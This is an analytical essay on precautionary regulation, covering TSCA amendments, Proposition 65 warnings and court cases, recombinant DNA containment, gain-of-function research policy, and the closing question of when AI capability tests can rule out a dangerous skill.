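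Regulators also use read-across in the PFAS case. Nobody can test thousands of related chemicals one at a time, so officials rely on what the chemicals have in common, above all their persistence. A company that uses similarity to show safety cannot fairly object to the method itself when officials use it to show danger. Both companies and officials have to explain why the shared feature matters for the harm in question.

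In the United States, the dispute in 2026 was over whether to keep the trigger. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act*, dated 14 January 2026, would restore much of the 1976 scheme by changing a few words in the section on orders.

| | 1976 Act | 2016 amendments | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is insufficient information enough for an order? | No, the EPA must also find possible risk or substantial exposure | Yes | No, the EPA must also find that an unreasonable risk is more likely than not to occur, or substantial exposure |
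| Does the EPA have to restrict the chemical? | No, it "may" issue an order | Yes, it "shall" issue an order | No, it "may" issue an order or a rule on new uses |
| What if the EPA misses its deadline? | The company can start | The company must wait | The company must wait, and the EPA must explain the delay in writing |

The standard of proof in the first row would be stricter than in 1976, when the EPA had to find only that a chemical "may present" a risk. The EPA would have to say both that it lacked the information to evaluate a chemical and that harm was more likely than not, which it could seldom do honestly. Under the expected-loss rule, a standard this high suits only very costly safeguards, and requiring workers to wear gloves is rarely that costly. The agency could still act where exposure was substantial, but for a toxic chemical made in small amounts, it would again need the missing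 data to justify acting.

Other parts of the draft are better. The EPA would give priority to chemicals meant to replace more dangerous ones, which addresses the main harm from delay. It would also have to end an order once it found the order no longer necessary, giving companies a clearer way out of restrictions. A more doubtful provision would let the agency exempt a chemical, and presume it safe unless there was evidence otherwise, if a regulator in another OECD country had approved it for the same use. If officials counted a REACH registration as approval, a file that no one at the European Chemicals Agency had read closely could help a company avoid EPA review.

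Republicans and Democrats divided sharply over the draft at a hearing on 22 January (Bloomberg Government, *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law*, 2026). In February, Senate Republicans released their own draft, which focused on new chemicals. Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, warning that children would suffer (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

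Congress put off the amendments as the November elections approached. A temporary spending law extended the EPA's authority to collect fees from 30 September to 11 December (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the substance of the law alone. In early December the EPA therefore still had to restrict any new chemical it knew too little about, and was days away from losing the fees that help pay for assessing them.

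## Proposition 65: warnings unless safety is shown

An EPA order that limits production or requires gloves costs a chemical company money, so the company has a reason to produce evidence that would end the order. California's Proposition 65 also requires a safeguard when a danger can't be ruled out, but the safeguard is often just a sentence on a label. Voters adopted the law, formally the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act, in November 1986. It requires a business with ten or more employees to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing anyone in California to a listed chemical, unless the business can show that the exposure poses no significant risk.

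The list now has about 900 chemicals, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). California lists a chemical as a carcinogen if the state's experts find that valid tests clearly show it causes cancer, if one of five scientific bodies has identified it as a carcinogen, or if a government agency already requires a cancer label. Like Noah Sachs's scheme, the law requires an initial sign of hazard, and it accepts evidence from animals as enough. But a listing shows only that a chemical can cause cancer at some dose, which may be far above what people get from any product.

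### What a business has to show

For a carcinogen, "no significant risk" means no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, even 1,000 times the actual exposure must have no observable effect. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, puts the burden on the defendant to show that an exposure meets the relevant standard.

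Nobody could meet the cancer standard by observing people. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so ruling out one extra case per 100,000 people would require comparing two groups of roughly 38 billion people each. Toxicologists instead give animals high doses and use the results to estimate the risk to people at low doses, usually by assuming that the risk falls in proportion to the dose.

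The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which runs the programme, has done this calculation for many listed chemicals and published safe levels. Its level for acrylamide, which forms in some foods during cooking, is 0.2 micrograms a day. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the food-law professor Neal Fortin calculates that a single French fry contains about that much. A business can rely on the published level or hire experts to defend a different one.

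Some businesses have made the required showing. Beech-Nut and other food companies persuaded a California court that lead exposure from their baby foods and juices, averaged over the days between servings, was below the state's limit of 0.5 micrograms a day. An appeals court agreed in 2015. For example, a food with 2 micrograms of lead per serving, eaten once a week, averages 0.29 micrograms a day. Dozens of pending cases concern whether companies may also average cadmium this way, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

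Companies can ask OEHHA for a ruling on a particular use, but ordinarily nobody examines their evidence until somebody sues. A good study therefore gives a company a defence in court rather than approval in advance, which is what a doctor gets by meeting the licensing requirements.

### Why companies warn without testing

Anyone acting in the public interest can sue over a missing warning after giving 60 days' notice, if no public prosecutor takes the case. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, which can add up to more than $900,000 over a year. A successful private plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty and recovers reasonable legal fees. To start a case, the plaintiff only has to make a credible allegation that the product contains some of the chemical. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California repeated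 a state court's description of bringing such a case as "almost absurdly easy".

Greenberg Traurig counted over 2,600 private notices of alleged Proposition 65 violations in roughly the first half of 2026. The testing firm Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2025) lists 297 settlements and judgments over lead alone in the third quarter of 2025. Metals made up about two-thirds of all settlements and judgments that quarter, so the total must have been between 400 and 500. According to the National Law Review, the Attorney General calculated that one plaintiff's lawyers had sent well over 300 notices about lead since 2020 and collected at least $7,079,750 in fees and costs.

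As an invented example, suppose such a company earns $200,000 a year in California from a snack that contains a listed chemical, and that a warning would drive away 0.5% of its customers.

| Choice | Illustrative cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Print a warning | $1,000 for labels and $5,000 in lost profit: $6,000 |
| Remove the chemical | $40,000 |
| Print nothing and do no tests | 50% chance of a $100,000 settlement: $50,000 |
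| Prove that the exposure is safe | $60,000 for tests and experts, and a 10% chance of a $150,000 lawsuit anyway: $75,000 |

Warning customers is the cheapest option whether or not the snack is dangerous. Removing the chemical would cost less than warning only if the warning drove away about 4% of customers, and proving safety would cost less than warning only if the warning drove away more than 7%. The law sets no penalty for an unnecessary warning, and no private plaintiff can earn a fee by challenging one. Fortin says many businesses put warnings on every food they sold that contained acrylamide.

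Readers learn very little from these labels. Suppose that 5 in every 100 products with a listed chemical exceed the risk level, and that all 5 carry a warning, along with 60 of the other 95. A product with a warning then has about an 8% chance of exceeding that level, compared with 5% for all products with a listed chemical. The warnings were even less informative before August 2018, when they did not have to name a chemical. They must now name at least one, but still do not have to give the dose.

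Business groups complain that this causes what CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Proposition 65* (2025) calls "consumer fatigue". CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, has an interest in weakening the law, but when OEHHA considered acrylamide warnings on food in 2003, the agency also acknowledged that they could cause "warning fatigue" and put people off foods they needed for a balanced diet.

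### Twelve years of litigation over coffee

California listed acrylamide in 1990 as an industrial chemical. In 2002 researchers discovered that it also forms when people fry, roast or bake certain plant foods, including coffee beans. In 2010 a private plaintiff, the Council for Education and Research on Toxics, sued coffee companies including Starbucks for failing to warn customers. It alleged that a 12-ounce cup contained about ten times OEHHA's safe level. If risk is proportional to dose, drinking a cup that size every day for life would cause one extra cancer in 10,000 people.

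Judge Elihu Berle of the California Superior Court rejected the companies' defences in two stages. In 2015 they failed to prove that the risk was insignificant, and in May 2018 they failed to prove that coffee deserved a more lenient limit. The companies had the burden of proof, so Berle ruled against them without finding that coffee causes cancer. Kelley Drye's *§ 25704. Exposures to Listed Chemicals in Coffee Posing No Significant Risk* notes that the 2018 decision put dozens of sellers in breach of the law and caused a widespread backlash.

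OEHHA proposed an exemption the following month. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explained that a very large number of human studies had not shown that coffee increases cancer, and that coffee drinkers had lower rates of liver and uterine cancer. OEHHA had in effect changed the danger to be ruled out from the acrylamide in coffee to coffee as a whole. That makes sense, because people consume that acrylamide together with the rest of the coffee. But scientists have studied coffee far more thoroughly than most foods, and a biscuit maker could not have assembled comparable evidence about biscuits.

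The exemption took effect in October 2019 and gave the companies a complete defence, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Berle ruled for them in August 2020. CalChamber's *Coffee Distributors Win Prop.65 Acrylamide Lawsuit* (2020) says, less accurately, that they had met their burden of showing that acrylamide in coffee does not cause cancer. An appeals court upheld the result in October 2022, so after twelve years the companies did not have to give the warning, because the state had supplied the proof for them.

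OEHHA also proposed to help makers of other foods by exempting chemicals formed in cooking if the manufacturer had reduced them to the lowest feasible level, which would have rewarded companies for lowering exposure. The state office that reviews regulations rejected the proposal in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *New acrylamide Prop 65 lawsuits*. By then, private plaintiffs had sent several hundred notices over acrylamide in snack foods. FDLI's *California Chamber of Commerce v. Becerra* (2022) reports that before CalChamber challenged the warnings in 2019, every snack case had settled, so no court had decided whether acrylamide causes cancer.

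### Free speech and the burden of proof

CalChamber argued that California was forcing companies to make claims about their products that scientists had not established. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts readily allow compulsory commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Otherwise, the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

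California first required a warning that acrylamide was "known to the State of California to cause cancer". That wording implied that the state had found that acrylamide causes cancer, when the warning was required because the danger had not been ruled out. After a court blocked enforcement in 2021, the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment offered a more accurate warning, and in 2025 it added another that let companies quote the International Agency for Research on Cancer's conclusion that acrylamide is "probably carcinogenic to humans".

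In May 2025 the federal court found all three versions of the warning unconstitutional. It accepted that each sentence of the newest version was true, but held that shoppers would take the warning as a whole to mean that the food raises their risk of cancer, which scientists still dispute. CalChamber's epidemiologist had reviewed 62 studies of people and found no consistent evidence of a link. The state's experts replied that such studies are poor at detecting a cancer that takes decades to develop, and one cited recent studies that reported links with ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer.

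The state's experts were right that a lack of consistent findings does not rule out a small risk. But the First Amendment puts the burden of proof on the state when it compels speech, so uncertainty now counted in the companies' favour. Proposition 65 requires a business to warn if it cannot prove safety, but under the court's ruling the state cannot compel that warning without strong scientific agreement that there is a risk. When the evidence is ambiguous, the First Amendment therefore overrides Proposition 65.

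The Attorney General appealed in June 2025, and mediation was set for February 2026. Other industries have since used the same argument. National Law Review's *Proposition 65* (2026) describes an August 2025 ruling against warnings for titanium dioxide in cosmetics, as well as earlier success against warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate.

The latest decision concerns diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient in shampoos and lotions. A cosmetics trade association argued that the case against DEA rested on one study of a cancer-prone strain of mice, and that a parallel study in rats had found no link. On 23 June 2026 a federal judge permanently barred the Attorney General from enforcing cancer warnings for DEA in cosmetics and personal care products. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026) says that the Attorney General agreed to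 the judgment but still disputes that the warning is unconstitutional, and can ask the court to lift the order if the science changes. The law firm thinks the order should stop private lawsuits too, but it does not name private plaintiffs, and according to the National Law Review, some have continued.

These rulings mainly threaten warnings based on disputed science. They do not help a company whose product contains enough lead to be dangerous. But disputed science is where requiring safeguards when danger can't be ruled out differs from requiring them only when danger has been found. A safeguard that compels speech is legally weakest in those cases because it can make a company endorse a disputed claim, which an order to wear gloves does not do.

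### Whether the law reduced exposure

Defenders of Proposition 65 point out that a company can avoid both the label and the lawsuit by removing the chemical, and there is good evidence that some companies do this. In 2008 the makers of several brands of potato chips settled with California by agreeing to reduce acrylamide to 275 parts per billion. A 28-gram bag at that level still contains 7.7 micrograms, almost 40 times OEHHA's daily amount, so the settlement reduced acrylamide without meeting the formal standard. CalChamber complained to the federal court that earlier settlements were making companies "needlessly reformulate their products", which confirms that the law changes what companies sell.

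Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 companies for a study published in 2025. Most said the law had prompted them to reformulate. The participants were a small group of volunteers describing their own conduct, so the study helps explain how the law works but cannot show how often companies reformulate.

The evidence on exposure is weaker. *Determining EDC exposure* gives national survey data on chemicals in American women's urine. Bisphenol A (BPA), used in some plastics and can linings, fell from 2.8 micrograms per gram of creatinine in 2003–04 to 1.2 in 2015–16, but California did not require warnings for BPA until 2016. A marker of dibutyl phthalate, a plastic softener that California listed in 2005, stayed at about 23 until 2007–08 and then fell to about 10 by 2011–12. Congress banned that softener from children's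 toys in 2008, so Proposition 65 may have contributed little.

Separating the causes is difficult because a company that reformulates for California often sells the new version everywhere, which leaves no unaffected state for comparison. The replacement chemical can also be harmful. Some makers of receipt paper replaced BPA with the closely related bisphenol S, which is now on the Proposition 65 list too and accounted for almost a fifth of all notices in 2025.

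Cancer statistics cannot show the law's effect either. If all 39 million Californians faced an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000, the result would be about 390 cancers over their lifetimes, or roughly five a year, too few to detect in those statistics. The law has clearly improved some products, but the available evidence does not show how much of the national fall in exposure it caused.

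### A safeguard cheaper than the proof

Proposition 65 shows that requiring a safeguard whenever a danger can't be ruled out encourages testing only if the safeguard costs the company more than the evidence needed to remove it, including the expected cost of defending that evidence in court. When the safeguard is cheaper, the company adopts it and doesn't investigate the danger. An AI developer faces a similar temptation to skip testing when a model has a precautionary rating and its filters are already running.

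The expected-loss rule seems to favour such a trigger because C is very small for a company that only has to print a label. C is larger for the public, because each unnecessary label makes shoppers less likely to heed the necessary ones, a harm the company does not bear. The public's C also grows as more companies warn.

Making warnings more expensive would encourage testing, but it would also penalise companies that warn for good reason. A better remedy is to share the cost of showing that products are safe. OEHHA's coffee exemption covered every seller, and each published safe level saves many businesses from commissioning their own calculation. Officials could do more of this for common foods, starting with those where warnings are frequent and the risk is probably low.

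California's latest reform concerns settlements. According to the Assembly's analysis, some had produced neither a warning nor a reduction in exposure. In one 2024 case, a court approved a settlement over canned fish even though the Attorney General objected that it let mercury exposure rise without a warning. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) requires courts to find that a private settlement provides a public benefit before they approve it. The bill became law on 27 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). It should stop some of the worst settlements, but it does not lower the cost of proof. The version that the Assembly analysed in March also required a settlement over a missing warning either to reduce exposure or to add the warning, so a company could have met that condition by adding a label without reducing exposure.

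## Recombinant DNA: strict containment, later relaxed

Biologists in the 1970s restricted their own recombinant DNA experiments over a danger nobody had demonstrated. This gave them a strong reason to find out whether the danger was real, whereas Proposition 65 gives companies little reason to do so. The biologists studied the danger and lifted most of the restrictions within about eight years.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined DNA from different sources and copied it inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Biologists call such combined molecules recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people and spread.

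The biochemist Paul Berg, who had already put off one such experiment, met with a small group of scientists in April 1974 to discuss the problem. In a letter to *Science* that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to defer certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

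Some of the signatories later wrote that they had acted on conjecture, without scientific evidence that the experiments could be hazardous. Their letter put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. It also proposed ending the pause with an international conference to assess the risks.

### From a moratorium to containment

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 participants. They could not say how likely the feared accidents were, but thought they could rank experiments by how worrying they seemed. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes it, they recommended matching containment to each experiment's "perceived hypothetical risk". Most research could then resume under safeguards milder than a complete halt.

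The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into stricter guidelines in June 1976. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a federal notice, acknowledges that the recommendations would have allowed the work under looser conditions.

The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered air). The drafters stopped at four because they thought nobody could assess the hazards accurately enough to justify finer distinctions. Laboratories now use a similar scale of biosafety levels, and Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after them.

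Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The middle grade required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside. By the rule of three, showing this takes a test of about 300 million bacteria with no survivors. Testers can seldom rule out such a rare event by counting, but here they could because less than a millilitre of culture contains that many bacteria.

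The required containment depended on guesses about what might go wrong. DNA from monkeys needed stricter containment than DNA from frogs, because monkey DNA seemed more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. NIH prohibited some experiments at any containment level, including putting genes for potent toxins into bacteria. It also banned the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

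The guidelines were mandatory only for research that NIH supported. They also hampered some of that research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a military laboratory in England for P4 facilities, and the experiment failed. Scientists working with the company Genentech succeeded first, using a gene they had built chemically, which needed much less containment because it could not carry a hidden virus.

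### The Falmouth meeting

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. Biologists had been growing K-12 since 1922, and it no longer survived well in the human gut. Participants also pointed out that a bacterium needs many genes working together to cause disease, so adding one or two was unlikely to be enough. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to NIH that they had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

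Several participants objected that people were reading too much into the meeting's findings. K-12 might pass its foreign DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut, and a laboratory worker could fall ill without starting an epidemic. The meeting had ruled out only one danger, but its findings could easily be reported as ruling out danger in general. Some scientists were then lobbying against bills in Congress that would have given the guidelines the force of law, and Gorbach's letter helped them.

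Another reason for reassurance came that year, when researchers discovered that most animal genes come in separate pieces, which animal cells join up before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so an animal gene copied directly into *E. coli* would rarely produce a working protein. This evidence came from basic research into how genes work rather than from safety tests.

### Testing a worst case

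Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents. Infected mice produce antibodies, so the researchers could detect even infections that caused no illness. They put the virus's complete genome into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice.

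If the bacteria could not infect mice with polyoma under these conditions, bacteria carrying a stray fragment of a less infectious virus were unlikely to infect anyone. The team had chosen a combination that should have been more dangerous than almost all others, so it did not have to test every one.

The guidelines slowed an experiment whose results later helped justify relaxing them. The experiment required P4 containment, and NIH carried it out at Fort Detrick in Maryland, formerly the centre of the US Army's biological weapons programme. A lawsuit on behalf of a local child sought to stop it, but a federal judge refused in 1978. A ban without exceptions for carefully contained research would have prevented the experiment.

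The team published its main results in 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral genome did not become infected. However, some recombinant DNA containing two copies of the genome, joined end to end, could infect mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself.

The strength of such a result depends on whether the researchers count mice or bacteria. Suppose 50 mice each swallow a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. By the rule of three, the chance of infection per mouse could still be as high as 6%. But if each bacterium acts independently, the same rule puts the chance per bacterium below about one in 17 billion, so a worker who accidentally swallowed a few thousand bacteria would face a negligible risk.

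The experiments gave strong evidence that copying a tumour virus's genome in weakened *E. coli* was safer than handling the virus. They could not show that people would react as mice did, or that the DNA would stay harmless if it reached a hardier strain. They also gave no evidence about other kinds of harm, such as a gut bacterium producing a toxin or hormone. In 1979 Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon raised the problem in *Nature*, asking whether recent experiments had assessed all the risks.

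### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

NIH relaxed the rules in stages, and had already begun before the team published its results.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH lowered many containment levels and exempted some types of experiment |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 could take place at the lowest level |
| July 1981 | NIH exempted most work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Case-by-case review replaced the outright bans |

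The exemptions rested partly on inference, because the polyoma tests covered one virus while the exemptions covered many kinds of DNA. The inference was reasonable for K-12, since the evidence that the bacterium was weak applied whatever DNA it carried. It was less reasonable for toxin genes, and NIH kept special controls on those.

Biologists soon began to say the caution had been excessive. James Watson publicly regretted signing the 1974 letter. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research, and the restrictions delayed work on cancer viruses and human genes. Some of the strongest evidence of safety came after NIH relaxed the rules, when laboratories did recombinant DNA experiments for decades with little special containment.

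That record shows that the danger was small, but nobody had it in 1974, so it doesn't prove the caution was a mistake. The moratorium is easy to defend under the expected-loss rule, because waiting seven months for a conference did little harm compared with what a spreading tumour virus could do. The strictest requirements of 1976 are harder to defend after 1977, when scientists had better reasons to think K-12 was safe but still had to find P4 laboratories.

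Defenders of Asilomar, including Berg, argue that its caution allowed the research to continue with public support. According to The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, the participants aimed to draw up guidelines that would let the science proceed without undue risk. Containment let researchers do most experiments in some form and gain experience with them. An indefinite moratorium would have kept the public just as safe but produced much less evidence.

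A more troubling objection is that scientists judged a danger created by their own work. *Dealing With Experts*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, argued that experts' estimates of risks and benefits depended on their faith in technology and their own stake in it. NIH paid for the research and wrote the rules. Its advisory committee consisted almost entirely of scientists until 1978, when the government added more members to represent the public. In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH kept them compulsory while making them much weaker.

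The objection is a good reason to want outsiders to examine the evidence, though it does not prove that the scientists were wrong, and later experience suggests they were right about K-12. Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that ordinary citizens could handle a technical question of this kind without simply choosing the most restrictive answer. In 1976 the city halted high-containment recombinant work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents with no stake in the research to study it. After several months, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additional precautions.

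### Agents nobody has identified

Laboratories still apply safeguards to unfamiliar microbes when they cannot rule out a danger. The American biosafety manual advises handling an agent closely related to one that requires biosafety level 4, the highest, at that same level until there are enough data to confirm or change it.

The default is much less strict for an ordinary patient specimen. The World Health Organization has advised using at least level 2 when little is known about a sample. Level 2 involves protective clothing, limited access and a safety cabinet for work that might spray droplets. Hospitals test a great many samples, and sending them all to a level 4 laboratory would delay treatment for patients whose infections turn out to be familiar.

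In early 2020, American officials let laboratories run routine diagnostic tests for the new coronavirus at biosafety level 2 but required level 3 for growing the virus, which produces far more of it. They could require the extra protection without first settling how dangerous the virus was.

NIH (2024) gave similar advice on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Because the technology and its effects are more uncertain, a risk assessment may need to consider more possible harms, including harms to other species. It also set level 2 as the minimum for this research.

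NIH plans to replace the guidelines it first issued in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy covering all laboratory biomedical research with known or potential risks to human health from disease agents, genetically modified organisms or toxins. The present guidelines apply to recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so an ordinary experiment with a dangerous natural virus can fall outside them. The draft would cover such experiments and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. It would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026.

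### When research may create the danger

Containment is harder to rely on when an experiment could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do some of this work to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, but the altered pathogen could escape. Evidence that K-12 is a feeble host does not apply to a flu virus already suited to infecting mammals. Researchers also cannot safely wait for accidents to reveal how likely escape is, since one accident could cause a pandemic.

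In October 2014, after controversial studies of bird flu and accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for projects that officials "reasonably anticipated" would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10.

The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that NIH lifted the funding ban in December 2017 and added a layer of review. A project needed this review if officials reasonably expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The original pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to cause severe disease. According to Reason (2025), the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The funding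 agencies decided which experiments the panel saw.

NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, but did not send it to the review panel because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. In one experiment, mice with a human version of a cell receptor became sicker from an altered virus than from the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that this result was unexpected, and that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source. Under a cannot-rule-out trigger, the lack of evidence about human infection would have been a reason to hold the review.

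### How "reasonably anticipated" works

Officials need a rule they can apply before an experiment, when nobody knows the result. Requiring proof that the experiment will create a dangerous pathogen would be useless, since researchers can seldom be sure. But reviewing every experiment that could conceivably create one would mean reviewing a lot of ordinary microbiology.

Under the 2024 US policy, an outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need high confidence that it would happen. The definition excluded outcomes they considered technically possible but highly unlikely.

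This standard requires less evidence than a finding of danger but more than an inability to rule it out. The policy did not give a number, so experts who agree that the chance is 1% can still disagree about whether it is non-trivial. Suppose a more dangerous virus would have a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping and, if it escaped, a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. A 1% chance of creating the virus would then represent an expected loss of $1 million, so a $50,000 review would be worth its cost if it removed more than 5% of that risk, even if most experts considered the outcome highly unlikely.

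The rule also depends on experts having some basis for a prediction. When they know little about a virus, they may have no specific expectation, so the experiment can escape review. A bill in the U.S. Congress has the same weakness because it defines one category of risky research by what scientists can reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding". To work as a precaution, such a rule must require review of any agent too poorly understood to assess.

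Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the 2024 policy would send more studies to special review, but fewer than the government had first proposed. NIH said the policy also expanded the list of agents covered by the rules on research that others could misuse. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

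### The 2026 policy

The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, lists seven worrying outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, better able to infect new hosts or more resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy applies to research that could produce one of these outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society.

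| How likely is a listed outcome? | Treatment under the policy |
|---|---|
| Researchers seek it, achieve it or run a substantial risk of it | No federal funding |
| The research could potentially produce it | Funding only after independent review |
| Possible but highly unlikely | No independent review, but researchers must confirm their assessment in writing |

The middle row requires safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out. Researchers must first recognise that an outcome has a "non-trivial" chance of happening, wording the policy keeps from 2024. They must then submit an assessment and a plan to keep the project outside the prohibited category. Reviewers must ensure that the research does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function work, so doubt should count against the project. They should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, but the funding agency makes the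 final decision.

The top row is stricter than anything in the 1976 guidelines' containment system, because a better laboratory does not make prohibited research eligible. The policy describes the required safety plan as a way to prevent the prohibited work rather than to do it safely. A worst-case experiment like the polyoma test would therefore be hard to fund today if it ran a substantial risk of producing a listed outcome with serious consequences. That may be the right choice for a virus that could cause a pandemic, but it also means that scientists cannot use such an experiment to show that the restriction is unnecessary.

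Researchers judge their own projects first and so have a chance to avoid review. The independent body may therefore audit up to 25% of their statements that a project falls outside the rules. By the formula used for REACH, auditing at the maximum rate would deter evasion if the penalty were more than three times what a researcher saved by it. Losing federal life-science funding for up to five years would usually far exceed that. But the penalty can also apply to a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result, so a cautious scientist may avoid a whole field, including its harmless experiments.

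*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says it turns several complex and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces limited lists of pathogens with an approach based on possible consequences, which covers unfamiliar, unlisted agents. But researchers can check a list quickly, while reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a "substantial risk" or a serious consequence for society.

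The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy's purpose was to discourage all infectious-disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat disease.

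The pause has already affected work far from the worst pandemic risks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says that officials had paused 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a sudden uncontrollable outbreak is less likely. It also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying useful research does serious harm. Treating these projects like work on a fast-spreading flu virus ignores differences in both L and C.

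NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the projects will stay paused until agencies have issued instructions and established the independent review body. The policy called for the review body by mid-October. It gives agencies 120 days (until mid-November) to issue instructions in one passage and 180 days (until mid-January 2027) in another. NIH uses the earlier deadline, but the projects would stay paused even if agencies missed it. A researcher with good evidence that a paused tuberculosis project is safe still has to wait for the government to set up the body that can consider that evidence.

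## What evidence can rule out a dangerous AI capability

The polyoma experiment was good evidence of safety because the researchers would have noticed if the mice had been infected. AI testers often cannot be as sure of a negative result. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, or the test may have failed to bring it out.

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. The model then fails a test that a skilled model would pass only 40% of the time and an unskilled one would never pass. The chance that it has the skill falls only to about 20%. If a skilled model would instead pass 95% of the time, failing lowers the chance to about 2%.

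### Would the test have detected the skill?

Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real effect its assay sensitivity. In antidepressant trials, many patients improve on a placebo, and drugs that work have often failed to beat it in a single trial. If a company compares its new drug only with an old one and finds no difference, both drugs may have worked or neither may have. Researchers therefore add a placebo group. If the old drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, that counts against the new drug. If neither beats it, the trial was probably too insensitive to show anything about the new drug.

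The old drug serves as a positive control, which is something known to work and so should produce a positive result. In an AI test, the positive control could be a group of human experts or a model already known to have the skill. In a trial that measures how much a model helps people, it could be a group taught by a skilled human tutor. If the positive control fails, a model's failure on the same test should not count as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

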